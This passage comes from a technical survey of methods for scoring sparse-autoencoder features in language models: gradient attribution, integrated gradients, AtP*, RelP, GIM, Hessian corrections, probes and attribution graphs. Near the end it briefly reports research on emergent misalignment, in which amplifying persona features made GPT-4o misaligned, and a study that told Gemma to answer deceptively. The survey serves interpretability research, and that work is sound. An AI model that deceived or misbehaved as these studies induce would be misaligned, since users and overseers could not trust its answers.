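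Direct logit attribution misses any effect a feature has through later layers. Kramár and colleagues point out that nothing before the final token has a direct effect, because information reaches the final token only through attention. On the Sacramento prompt, a Kobe Bryant feature at the tokens of his name would therefore score zero. The method can also overstate a feature's effect. If a feature adds 1.00 to the score directly and causes a later layer to subtract 0.90, its direct logit attribution is 1.00, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.10. The method is most useful for features in the last few layers, which have few later layers to act through.

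### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by taking the gradient at many points between the replacement values and the actual ones. If z is the list of all activations and r the list of replacements, the score is

(zᵢ − rᵢ) × the average of ∂S/∂zᵢ over the straight path from r to z

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted the method to the connections between a model's components. A computer approximates the average as follows:

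1. choose m points along the path;
2. at each point, set the activations to the blended values, and run a forward and a backward pass;
3. average the m gradients and multiply by zᵢ − rᵢ.

In the example, C's gradient falls from 4 at the start of the path to 0.04 at the end and averages 1.33, so C scores 3 × 1.33 = 3.98, exactly its ablation effect. The six scores are now 2.00, 0.60, 3.98, 3.00, 0.00 and −1.50. They add up to 8.08, the difference between S with all features present and S with all of them at zero. Integrated gradients scores always add up to this difference (apart from rounding and the finite number of points), because adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change.

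The scores can add up to the correct total even when individual scores differ from the ablation effects. D still scores 3.00, although its ablation effect is 0.15. As all the features grow together, D is always slightly larger than E, so D gets all the credit for their shared term. The true ablation effects add up to only 5.23.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe a version that moves one component along its own path while everything else stays at its original value. This gives the exact ablation effect. For D, the gradient is zero up to 1.9, then 1.5 over the last 0.1, so the effect is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. But each component needs its own set of passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task on the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. One ordinary ablation gives the same answer in a single forward pass,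 so this method is pointless for someone who only wants the effect of removing a feature.

The joint path takes much less compute. Hanna and colleagues blend the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model) and use five points, so the entire model takes about five times as much compute as plain attribution. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits they found this way were at least as faithful as those found with plain attribution, and clearly more faithful on some tasks. Marks and colleagues blend the activations at one place in the model at a time and use ten points, so the compute they need also grows with the model's depth.

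The placement of the points can matter as much as their number. For C, five evenly spaced points that include the end of the path but not the start give 2.79. Ten that include the start but not the end give 4.57, and the midpoints of ten equal intervals give 3.98. Checking that the scores add up to the total change is a simple way to detect such errors.

### The 2024 fixes for attention and cancellation

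Kramár and colleagues compared attribution with exact patching in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two reasons why attribution missed important components. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

One reason is saturation in attention. A head computes a score for every earlier token by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. When one weight is already close to one, small changes to a query or key have almost no effect, but replacing the whole vector can shift attention to other tokens. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes. The fix greatly reduced the number of missed queries and keys. It helps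 less with SAE features, which usually affect queries and keys through intermediate steps that still rely on the gradient.

The other reason is that a feature's direct and indirect effects can partly cancel, so a modest error in one becomes a large error in the total. The feature above adds 1.00 directly and causes a later layer to subtract 0.90, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

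AtP\* counters this with a procedure called GradDrop:

1. for each layer in turn, run a backward pass that blocks the gradient through that layer's output;
2. compute every component's attribution from the altered gradient;
3. add up the absolute values over all L layers and divide by L − 1.

Suppose the feature is in the output of one layer of a ten-layer model, and the compensation happens in another. Blocking the compensating layer gives 1.00, blocking the feature's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The result is 1.08 / 9 = 0.12. It is this close to the true 0.10 only by luck, but it is now large enough for the feature to be noticed. GradDrop needs about L additional backward passes and discards the sign, so it doesn't show whether a feature supported the answer or opposed it.

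Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less necessary. A researcher explaining a single output has only one prompt, so Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* in that case. They then measure the top candidates exactly, and compare methods by the total compute needed to find the most important components this way.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

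Another approach keeps the single backward pass but changes how it treats particular operations. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. It divides the output score among the inputs of each layer, with rules designed to keep the total constant. In their experiments the changes were:

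| Operation | Changed treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the scale it divides by as a constant |
| Activation functions of the form x × Φ(x) | Treat Φ(x) as a constant |
| Product of two signals in a gated MLP | Give each signal half the credit |
| Linear layers | No change |

RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well each method's estimates correlated with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP raised the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and in GPT-2 small the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. For the residual stream in Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, RelP raised the correlation from 0.230 to only 0.549, so its success on small models may not carry over to large ones.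 With SAE features in Pythia-70M, RelP produced circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, without the additional passes.

Such a rule assumes that the replacement value is zero. In the example, it uses the tanh's average slope between 0 and 3, which is 1.33, instead of its slope at 3. This gives C its correct score of 3.98 when the replacement is zero. But if a contrasting prompt has C at 4, where the tanh is also nearly flat, the rule estimates an effect of −1.33, while the true effect is −0.02 and plain attribution gives −0.04. A rule that improves estimates for zero ablation can therefore make estimates for patching worse, although the reported results suggest that it helps on balance.

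*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes, together called GIM. Two of them are holding the normalisation scale constant and halving the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied. The halving corrects for double counting. If X = 3, Q = 4X and K = 5X, then QK = 180, and setting X to zero removes all 180. But multiplying the gradient by X gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, because the gradient counts X's influence once through Q and again through K. Halving gives the exact answer when both signals depend entirely on X, but Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it is too coarse when a feature affects one signal far more than the other.

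GIM's remaining change addresses redundancy inside attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two attention scores shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient for each score also vanishes in such cases. GIM computes the softmax with a higher temperature during the backward pass only, which spreads the weights more evenly. Tokens with different values then receive more weight, so the gradients no longer cancel.

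Edin and colleagues want to estimate what would happen if several redundant attention scores changed together, rather than the effect of a single ablation, and they say that whether this is desirable depends on the causal question. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how much of a model's performance a circuit preserves, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution. Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with the exact effects of patching single heads and found that GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution on 12 of 13 tasks. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM is therefore a questionable substitute for single ablations, but its benchmark results are a good reason to use it for finding groups of components that work together.

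### Estimating the error of the estimate

None of these methods shows which attributions to distrust on a particular prompt. Zhang and Wang address this by calculating the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change to the activations, which for removing a feature is −zᵢdᵢ, then

S(x + δ) − S(x) = δ·∇S + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution keeps only the first term on the right. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of S, and describes how the gradient changes with x. The quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ is usually the largest part of the error. If S is smooth enough, the bound on the remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ, so halving δ cuts the bound to an eighth.

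The reliability score compares the quadratic term with the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ·∇S|)

An R far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and an R near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example, C has a quadratic term of 0.35 and an estimate of 0.12, so R is about 3 and the estimate is clearly suspect. D has an R of zero, although its estimate is 20 times too large. The switch from D to E is a sharp corner with straight lines on both sides, so the curvature at D's current value is zero. The theory excludes sharp corners, and most current language models use smooth functions, but a sufficiently abrupt switch between redundant features could go undetected in the same way.

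H would be far too large to write out, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. The procedure is:

1. run a forward pass and a backward pass to get the gradient, keeping the record of how it was computed;
2. multiply the gradient by δ, which gives a single number;
3. run a backward pass on that number, which gives Hδ;
4. multiply by δ again, halve the result and add it to the estimate.

In tests this took about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution. For C it raises the estimate only from 0.12 to 0.47, because removing C is too large a change for one correction. The multi-step form divides the change into K equal steps and applies the correction at each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². With five steps, C's estimate is 3.91, which is close to the true 3.98. D's estimate falls from 3.00 to 0.60, which is still four times its true effect.

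Zhang and Wang found that corrections based only on the curvature of the component's own function, such as a neuron's activation function, produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction. These corrections take less computation, but the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. The main source of error is therefore how later layers respond to the change.

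Their main tests cover models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Plain attribution | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
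| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The 82% reduction on Llama's indirect object task is the main result for large models. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. The factual tasks hardly improve. On the smaller models, integrated gradients along each head's own path left errors of 32–64% on factual recall, even though the method gives the exact effect in theory. Ten integration points may have been too few, or something other than curvature may be responsible, but the paper doesn't establish which.

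In GPT-2 small, an attention head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task, at 0.77, but plain attribution estimates its effect at 0.17 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score is 1.32, and one correction raises its estimate to 0.40 and its rank to 12th. The overall order of the 144 heads hardly changes, so the correction mainly helps with a few badly underestimated components.

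Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a procedure they call screen, flag and fix. A researcher computes attributions for every component, flags those whose R exceeds a threshold, and corrects only the flagged ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. On GPT-2's indirect object task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with a reported 28% of the computation.

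R already contains the quadratic term, so once a researcher has computed R, the one-step correction needs almost no extra computation. Flagging therefore saves work only when the fix takes more computation, as the multi-step correction and exact ablation do. For features, exact ablation is usually the better choice, since it takes one forward pass and leaves no error. Exact results for a few features can also help correct the estimates for the rest, and a later method called Guided-AP is based on this idea.

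The quick version of the correction computes one Hessian product for all components together, then takes each component's share from the result. That share includes interactions with the other components, whereas the theory is about changing each component alone. Computing a separate product for each of 2,560 features would avoid this, but would take more compute than ablating them all.

Zhang and Wang leave the additional curvature of SAE encoders to later work. This curvature doesn't affect the ablations defined earlier, which change a feature's activation after the encoder has computed it, but it would matter if the altered vectors passed through SAEs at later layers. In an appendix, they test the correction on about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, again using the indirect object task. The correction reduced the average error by 81% in one layer and 86% in the other.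 There was little to correct, because the plain attributions already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects.

This is encouraging for using plain attribution on features, but it comes from one small model and from patching between prompts that differ only in the names they contain. Setting activations to zero often changes them more than such patching does. For attention heads on the same model and task, the median error of plain attribution was 4.9% when the replacement came from another prompt and 13.2% when it was zero.

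## Scores that do not intervene: activation strength, correlation and probes

Even plain gradient attribution needs a new backward pass for every output that someone wants to explain. Observational scores avoid this. A researcher runs the model normally, records activations and outputs, and ranks the features from those records alone. The main scores are:

| Score | How to compute it | What it needs |
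|---|---|---|
| Activation | zᵢ | this prompt |
| Activation times decoder norm | zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ | this prompt |
| Activation difference | mean zᵢ on one set of prompts minus mean zᵢ on another | two sets of prompts |
| Correlation | correlation of zᵢ with S, or with success at a task | many prompts and their outputs |
| Probe coefficient | slope of a linear model that predicts S, or a label, from activations | many prompts and their outputs or labels |

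Only the two activation scores at the top have a value for a single prompt. The others describe a feature's behaviour over a set of prompts, so using them to explain one output assumes that the feature behaved as usual on this prompt.

### What each score measures

Activation measures how strongly a feature is present. In the invented example, it ranks the features B, C, D, E, F, A. B comes first although it has almost no effect on the output, and A comes last although it has the second-largest ablation effect. F ranks above A even though it opposed the answer, because activations are never negative, so they can't distinguish support from opposition. The ranking also stays the same whichever output score is being explained. On the Sacramento prompt, activation would give the same list for "why Sacramento and not Albany?" as for "why a city at all?"

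People use activation strength largely because it comes with examples they can read. Templeton and colleagues collect the texts on which a feature is most active, along with random texts from evenly spaced bands between the maximum activation and zero, so that readers also see weaker activations. A researcher can collect these texts once for a whole dictionary and reuse them for every later question.

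Multiplying the activation zᵢ by the decoder norm ‖dᵢ‖ corrects for the arbitrary scale of dᵢ. The product is the length of the vector the feature adds to x, and therefore the size of the change zero ablation makes to x. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training data, multiplies a feature's mean activation by this norm and divides the result by a measure of how much the activation varies when the feature is on.

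A large change to x can have little effect on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen give an example from Gemma-2-9B. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing one feature changed x by a vector of length 97 but raised the probability only to 0.353. Removing another changed x by a vector of length only 24 and raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". They chose the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

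How often a feature is active is no better a guide. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) measured how this frequency correlated with whether a feature counted as causal, across 20 SAEs of four designs. In three designs, rarely active features were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In the fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active per token, the correlation was +0.74.

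An activation difference shows which features go with a behaviour by comparing their activations on prompts that show it and prompts that don't. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) averages two such differences to find features that separate one pool of responses from each of two others. According to its title, a label taken from a feature's top texts may describe when the feature is active rather than what it causes.

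Correlation uses the output directly, but it can't separate features that rise and fall together. If E in the example is always 0.1 below D, their shared term, 1.5 max(D, E), correlates perfectly with both, although removing E never changes S.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that someone trains to predict an output or a label from recorded activations. For a single feature, the probe coefficient is

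β = cov(zᵢ, S) / var(zᵢ)

and βzᵢ predicts how far S would fall if the feature were removed. This has the same form as gradient attribution, zᵢgᵢ, but β is a slope fitted across many prompts and gᵢ is the slope on this one.

Another problem with probes that have many inputs is that several sets of coefficients can predict equally well. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) keeps the 16 to 256 features whose mean activations differ most between two classes of text, then fits a probe with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Because the resulting coefficients are biased and depend on how many features enter the fit, it ranks each feature by its median position over several fits. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to distinguish true from false statements and varied the penalty on large weights. Training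 accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the top 30 features under the strongest penalty barely overlapped with the top 30 under no penalty (shared features made up 7% of the two lists combined).

### What the records leave open

More data of the same kind might seem to solve these problems. Guo, Li and Chen prove that it need not. Suppose a researcher has records of two prompts, with vectors x₁ and x₂. Take a direction v at right angles to x₁ − x₂, and imagine another model whose output is that of the real model plus

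t v·(x − x₁)

where t is any number. The extra term is zero on both prompts, so the two models produce identical records. But moving x by v (taken to have length 1) changes the imagined model's output by t more than the real model's. Since t could be anything, the records are compatible with any effect of that edit, positive or negative. No correlation, probe or other score computed from them can determine it.

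The same argument works for n prompts, which vary along at most n − 1 directions. Guo, Li and Chen compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, while the models' vectors have between 768 and 4,096 entries at each token. In the median case, more than 99% of the length of an edit lay outside the directions along which the prompts varied. A large, varied collection of text would cover many more directions, so the proof mostly undermines scores from small sets of similar prompts. It also applies only to someone who has just the records, since anyone with the model can compute the gradient.

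In their simplest case, the recorded vector is H = (X, X), so its two coordinates are always equal, and the output is the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of exactly 1, so it predicts that raising that coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the real effect is zero. If the output were the first coordinate instead, the records would be identical and the probe's prediction would be correct.

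Guo, Li and Chen then split the probe's error into three parts. They compare the change that the probe predicts with the first-order effect, which is the gradient estimate averaged over prompts:

predicted change − first-order effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Each part has a small example in which the other two are zero:

| Source of the gap | Example | Probe predicts | First-order effect |
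|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual: the slope across prompts differs from the average local slope | the output is x³, x is −1 or 1, and the edit raises x by 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term: the probe's coordinate varies together with others that the edit leaves alone | the (X, X) case | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance: the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive | the output is x²/4, x is 0 or 2, and the edit removes x | −0.5 | −1 |

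The covariance arises in ablation because removing a feature is a bigger edit on prompts where the feature is stronger. Adding a fixed amount of the feature to every prompt avoids it. In the bottom row, removing x lowers the output by 0.5 on average, so the probe is right and the gradient estimate is twice the true effect. A probe can therefore disagree with attribution and still be right, and only interventions can show which is closer to the true effect.

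### Testing probes against interventions

Guo, Li and Chen ran such interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks include country capitals, antonyms, indirect objects and subtraction. They scored outputs by the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure gradients and effects.

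They first took features that a statistical importance test had linked to each task, and fitted a probe to each feature's direction at the final token. The attribution for adding one unit of that direction was a median of only 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Sampling noise can inflate coefficients, so they simulated the effect of noise alone, and none of 20,000 simulations produced a median ratio as low as the real one.

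Next they picked the features with the largest probe coefficients and raised and lowered each one slightly. The coefficients were about 130 to 400 times the measured response, while attribution matched the response almost exactly. Small changes are the easiest test for a gradient, which by definition describes their effect.

Single-feature ablation is a harder test and closer to the problem of explaining one output, because the gradient comes from the same prompt as the ablation. Where removing a feature had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than chance because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and a probe at the final token predicts no change for every feature that is inactive there. Probes on a feature's average over the whole prompt largely avoid this problem, but their sign still differed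 from attribution's in 16 to 54% of cases. The gradient was less reliable for the size of an effect than for its sign. Its correlation with the measured effects was 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 on the two Gemma models.

The gradient is also unreliable for predicting the effects of large edits. When Guo, Li and Chen changed a feature by its maximum activation, the response differed from the attribution by more than half in 4 to 24% of the feature-task pairs from the importance test. At five times the maximum, the share rose to 65 to 74%. Ablation never changes a feature by more than its maximum at any one token, so this problem matters mostly for steering, in which researchers raise or lower a feature's activation to change the model's behaviour.

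They also chose sets of up to ten features by different rules and removed each set on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficients. In 24, they also had a larger average effect than sets chosen by difference in mean activation. The comparison somewhat favors attribution, however, because its rule selects features whose estimated effects add up to the largest total. The other rules ignore sign, so they can mix features that support the answer with features that oppose it, whose effects then cancel.

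### Input features and output features

Some features mainly register what is in the prompt, and others mainly promote particular next tokens. Arad and colleagues call them input features and output features. Their input score, the overlap between a feature's top-activating tokens and its favoured tokens, is observational. Their output score requires amplifying the feature. To calculate it, they take the best-placed of its favoured tokens and compute

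P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is that token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The feature's output score is P with the amplification minus P without it.

In both Gemma 2 models studied, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reverses in the last third of the layers, and both scores are low in between. A list of the most active features in an early layer may therefore describe the prompt accurately without explaining the answer well.

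*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* finds a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B using the weights alone. Early features align with the vectors that represent input tokens, and late features align with the vectors that produce output tokens. The Gemma models use the same vectors for both purposes, which makes the distinction less clear. Arad and colleagues compare input tokens with a list of favoured output tokens, so their input score may miss many early features in a model like Llama.

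Selecting features by output score improves steering. In free text generation, the average number of favoured tokens per text rose from about 0.5–0.6 without selection to 1.1–1.4 with a strict threshold. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods with a maximum score of 2, a threshold of 0.1 raised the SAE result from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These are gains of about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower SAE scores that the benchmark's creators had reported. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

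How well a feature can be described from its activations is a weak guide to how useful it is for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models. They scored each SAE on how well a language model could predict, from descriptions of its features, which texts activate them, and on how well those features steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30. They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.5% over selection by Arad's output score, and the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

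Both selection methods rely on strong amplification, so they don't explain ordinary runs, but they are good evidence that readable examples don't identify the most influential features.

### Features a probe uses and features the model uses

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features behind an accurate probe also drive the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. Their probe, a single direction w in the vector x at layer 20, separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways: by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely each feature's direction dᵢ aligns with the probe, and by the average size of the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, compared with the two or three expected by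 chance.

They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Chosen by probe alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| High on both the alignment and the gradient lists | 12.1% |
| Top of the alignment list | 6.1% |
| Top of the gradient list | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from broken output. The size of the edit does not explain them either. Removing the features at the top of the alignment list flipped half as many answers as removing the features high on both lists, even though the first group made up 13.9% of the length of x and the second only 5.7%.

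Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, without multiplying by activation, so their list can include features that are inactive on a given prompt. Their poor result for gradients therefore isn't evidence against gradient attribution. Ranking by alignment with the probe can also include inactive features, because w·dᵢ doesn't depend on the prompt.

Tiwari and colleagues chose the most successful set observationally, without gradients or interventions, by searching for a small group of features whose values of zᵢ(w·dᵢ) best reproduced the probe's output. Removing these 16 features flipped nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. An observational score can therefore find influential features when it includes activation and the probe's direction affects the behaviour, though checking the second condition requires an intervention.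 The study covers only one layer of one model, and a flip rate misses changes in the logit difference too small to reverse the answer.

### Observational scores as a first filter

A researcher can discard any feature that is inactive at every token without testing it, because zero-ablating it changes nothing. In the SAE of Der and colleagues, this rules out more than 99% of the dictionary at any given token. The shortcut doesn't work for mean ablation or patching, which can switch on a feature that was off.

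Any stricter threshold risks discarding important features. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the Lakers and California features both ranked between 51st and 100th by activation, so keeping only the top 50 would have lost them. The threshold should therefore be generous, and it is better applied to zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ than to zᵢ, because a very small change to x can matter only if the model is unusually sensitive to it.

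Several research teams use observational scores to choose candidate features and interventions to test them. *CorrSteer* (2025) correlates each feature's activation on generated tokens with task success, then discards features that don't improve performance when amplified. OpenAI has used a similar approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. According to *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), earlier work began with the features whose activations changed most after this training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), filtering and steering tests reduced the candidates to ten features. Amplifying them made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing them reduced misalignment in the retrained models. OpenAI's *Helpful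 assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same approach to the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most, amplifying each in turn to see whether it restored good behaviour.

An observational filter saves the most work in searches like these, which covered whole dictionaries and compared models or many responses. It saves much less for a single output, because gradient attribution already scores every active feature in the layer with little compute. In that case, the filter is worth using mainly when a researcher has stored activations but can't run the model again.

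## How far the scores agree when they rank the same features

Discarding weakly active features is safe only if activation and ablation rank features similarly. Few researchers have scored the same features with several methods and compared the rankings. The closest studies differ in the causal measure they use as a reference, whether they explain one output or an average over many, and whether their interventions test what a feature did or what it could do.

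### Two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues ran the comparison closest to the task of explaining one output. They used two short prompts and a dictionary of about one million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. For each prompt, they zero-ablated every active feature, one token at a time, and measured the change in a logit difference. They then compared these effects with the features' activations and gradient attributions.

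On the Kobe Bryant prompt, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Eight of the top ten features by attribution were among them, and the top five by attribution and by ablation were the same features in a different order. An overlap of three is poor but better than chance. A Los Angeles feature ranked 162nd by activation, so at least 162 features were active, and two random lists of ten would share at most about 0.6 features on average.

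The other prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", with "sad" as the answer and "happy" as the alternative. Attribution and ablation both ranked the same two features highest, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Several of the most active features responded to the marker at the start of the text. With those excluded, the wanting-to-be-alone feature also ranked first by activation, but it was followed by a feature for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". The last two reflect the prompt's wording and are less useful for explaining why the model chose "sad".

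Over the two prompts, attribution correlated with the ablation effects at about 0.81, and activation at 0.12. The ablations were done on the prompts being explained, so they test what each feature did there. The study is therefore good evidence for preferring attribution to activation, but it covers only one layer and two prompts, one of them somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features attribution and ablation picked out mostly reflected the output or low-level details of the input. So two scores can agree on a list of features that explains little, perhaps because the interesting computation happens in another layer.

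### Adding up influence over every route

Gradient attribution estimates a feature's total effect on the output but doesn't show the paths that produce it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a score that follows those paths. Their dictionary comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. They trained these dictionaries for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

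For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed and add back the reconstruction errors. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens, the errors and the likeliest outputs, and each edge is the contribution of one node to another. They compute a node's influence as follows:

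1. take the absolute value of every edge;
2. divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that they add up to one;
3. multiply the edges along each route from the node to an output, and add up the results for all routes;
4. average over the outputs, weighting each by its probability.

If A is the matrix of edges after step 2, the sums over all routes are the entries of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

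where the first term covers routes of one step, the second covers routes of two steps, and so on.

Because influence uses absolute values, it can rank features differently from the effect of removing them. In an invented example, an early feature U contributes 4 to a later feature V, which also receives 1 from a token. The output receives 3 from V and −1 directly from U. V's influence is 3/4 = 0.75. U's influence is 0.85, the sum of 1/4 for its direct route and 3/4 × 4/5 for its route through V, so U ranks first. But removing V lowers the output by 3, while removing U lowers it by only 1.4 if V weakens in proportion to its input. U's direct effect partly cancels its effect through V, but influence counts both routes as positive.

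Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. They then correlated each score with these ablation effects and averaged the correlations over the prompts. Influence predicted the effects best, followed by direct edges and then activation. In a separate test of how features affect one another, the rank correlation between influence and measured effects was 0.72.

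This test removes features that were present in a single prompt, so it measures their effects on that prompt. It is weaker for explaining a particular answer, because its reference measure, KL divergence, ignores the direction of an effect. The correlations also use the logarithm of each quantity, so a tenfold error matters as much for a feature with almost no effect as for one of the most important. A high correlation could therefore hide mistakes near the top of the list. The measured effects also depend on the range of layers over which each ablation holds the MLP outputs at precomputed values, and the researchers tried several ranges.

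The result also does not show that influence is better than ordinary gradient attribution, because Ameisen and colleagues did not include the gradient of the full model as a baseline. That gradient includes routes that pass through other features, which the direct edges leave out. The reason to build their graph is to learn these routes, but it requires roughly one backward pass per active feature, so someone who wants only a ranking could ablate each feature for about the same compute or less.

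The graph holds attention weights fixed, so a feature that works by directing attention can have a large ablation effect but very little influence in the graph. When a model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(B)". It did not reveal the role of three other features that seem to mark the correct option, although interventions showed that they were crucial. The researchers suspect that these features work by directing attention.

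### Removing the top features together

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared activation with attribution on many more inputs. Its method, GradSAE, averages each feature's gradient attribution over the input's tokens and keeps only features with a positive score. The baseline averages the activations without the gradient.

They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features at layer 9, and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each answer is a short phrase from a passage. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. For each one they removed the top features from every token at once and checked whether the answer was still exactly right:

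| Features removed | Still correct, chosen by activation | Still correct, chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| about 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The single-feature row is the most useful for judging a ranking of individual features. Removing the feature with the highest attribution broke about 20% of the answers, compared with 5% for the most active feature. The other rows measure the effect of removing a group, which may not equal the sum of its members' effects. Attribution was also better for choosing groups, as in Guo, Li and Chen's comparison, because it left out features that seemed to oppose the answer.

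The intervention replaced the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction and dropped the error term, but this is unlikely to have contributed to the damage. When Shu and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked features instead, as a control, at least 98% of the answers were preserved under either ranking.

The gap was larger in later layers. At layer 20, removing the larger groups of features left 9.1% of answers correct when the features were chosen by attribution and 73.8% when they were chosen by activation. At layer 31, the figures were 6.5% and 69.5%. Attribution also did better on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where removing one feature left 65.7% of answers correct, compared with 88.6% for activation.

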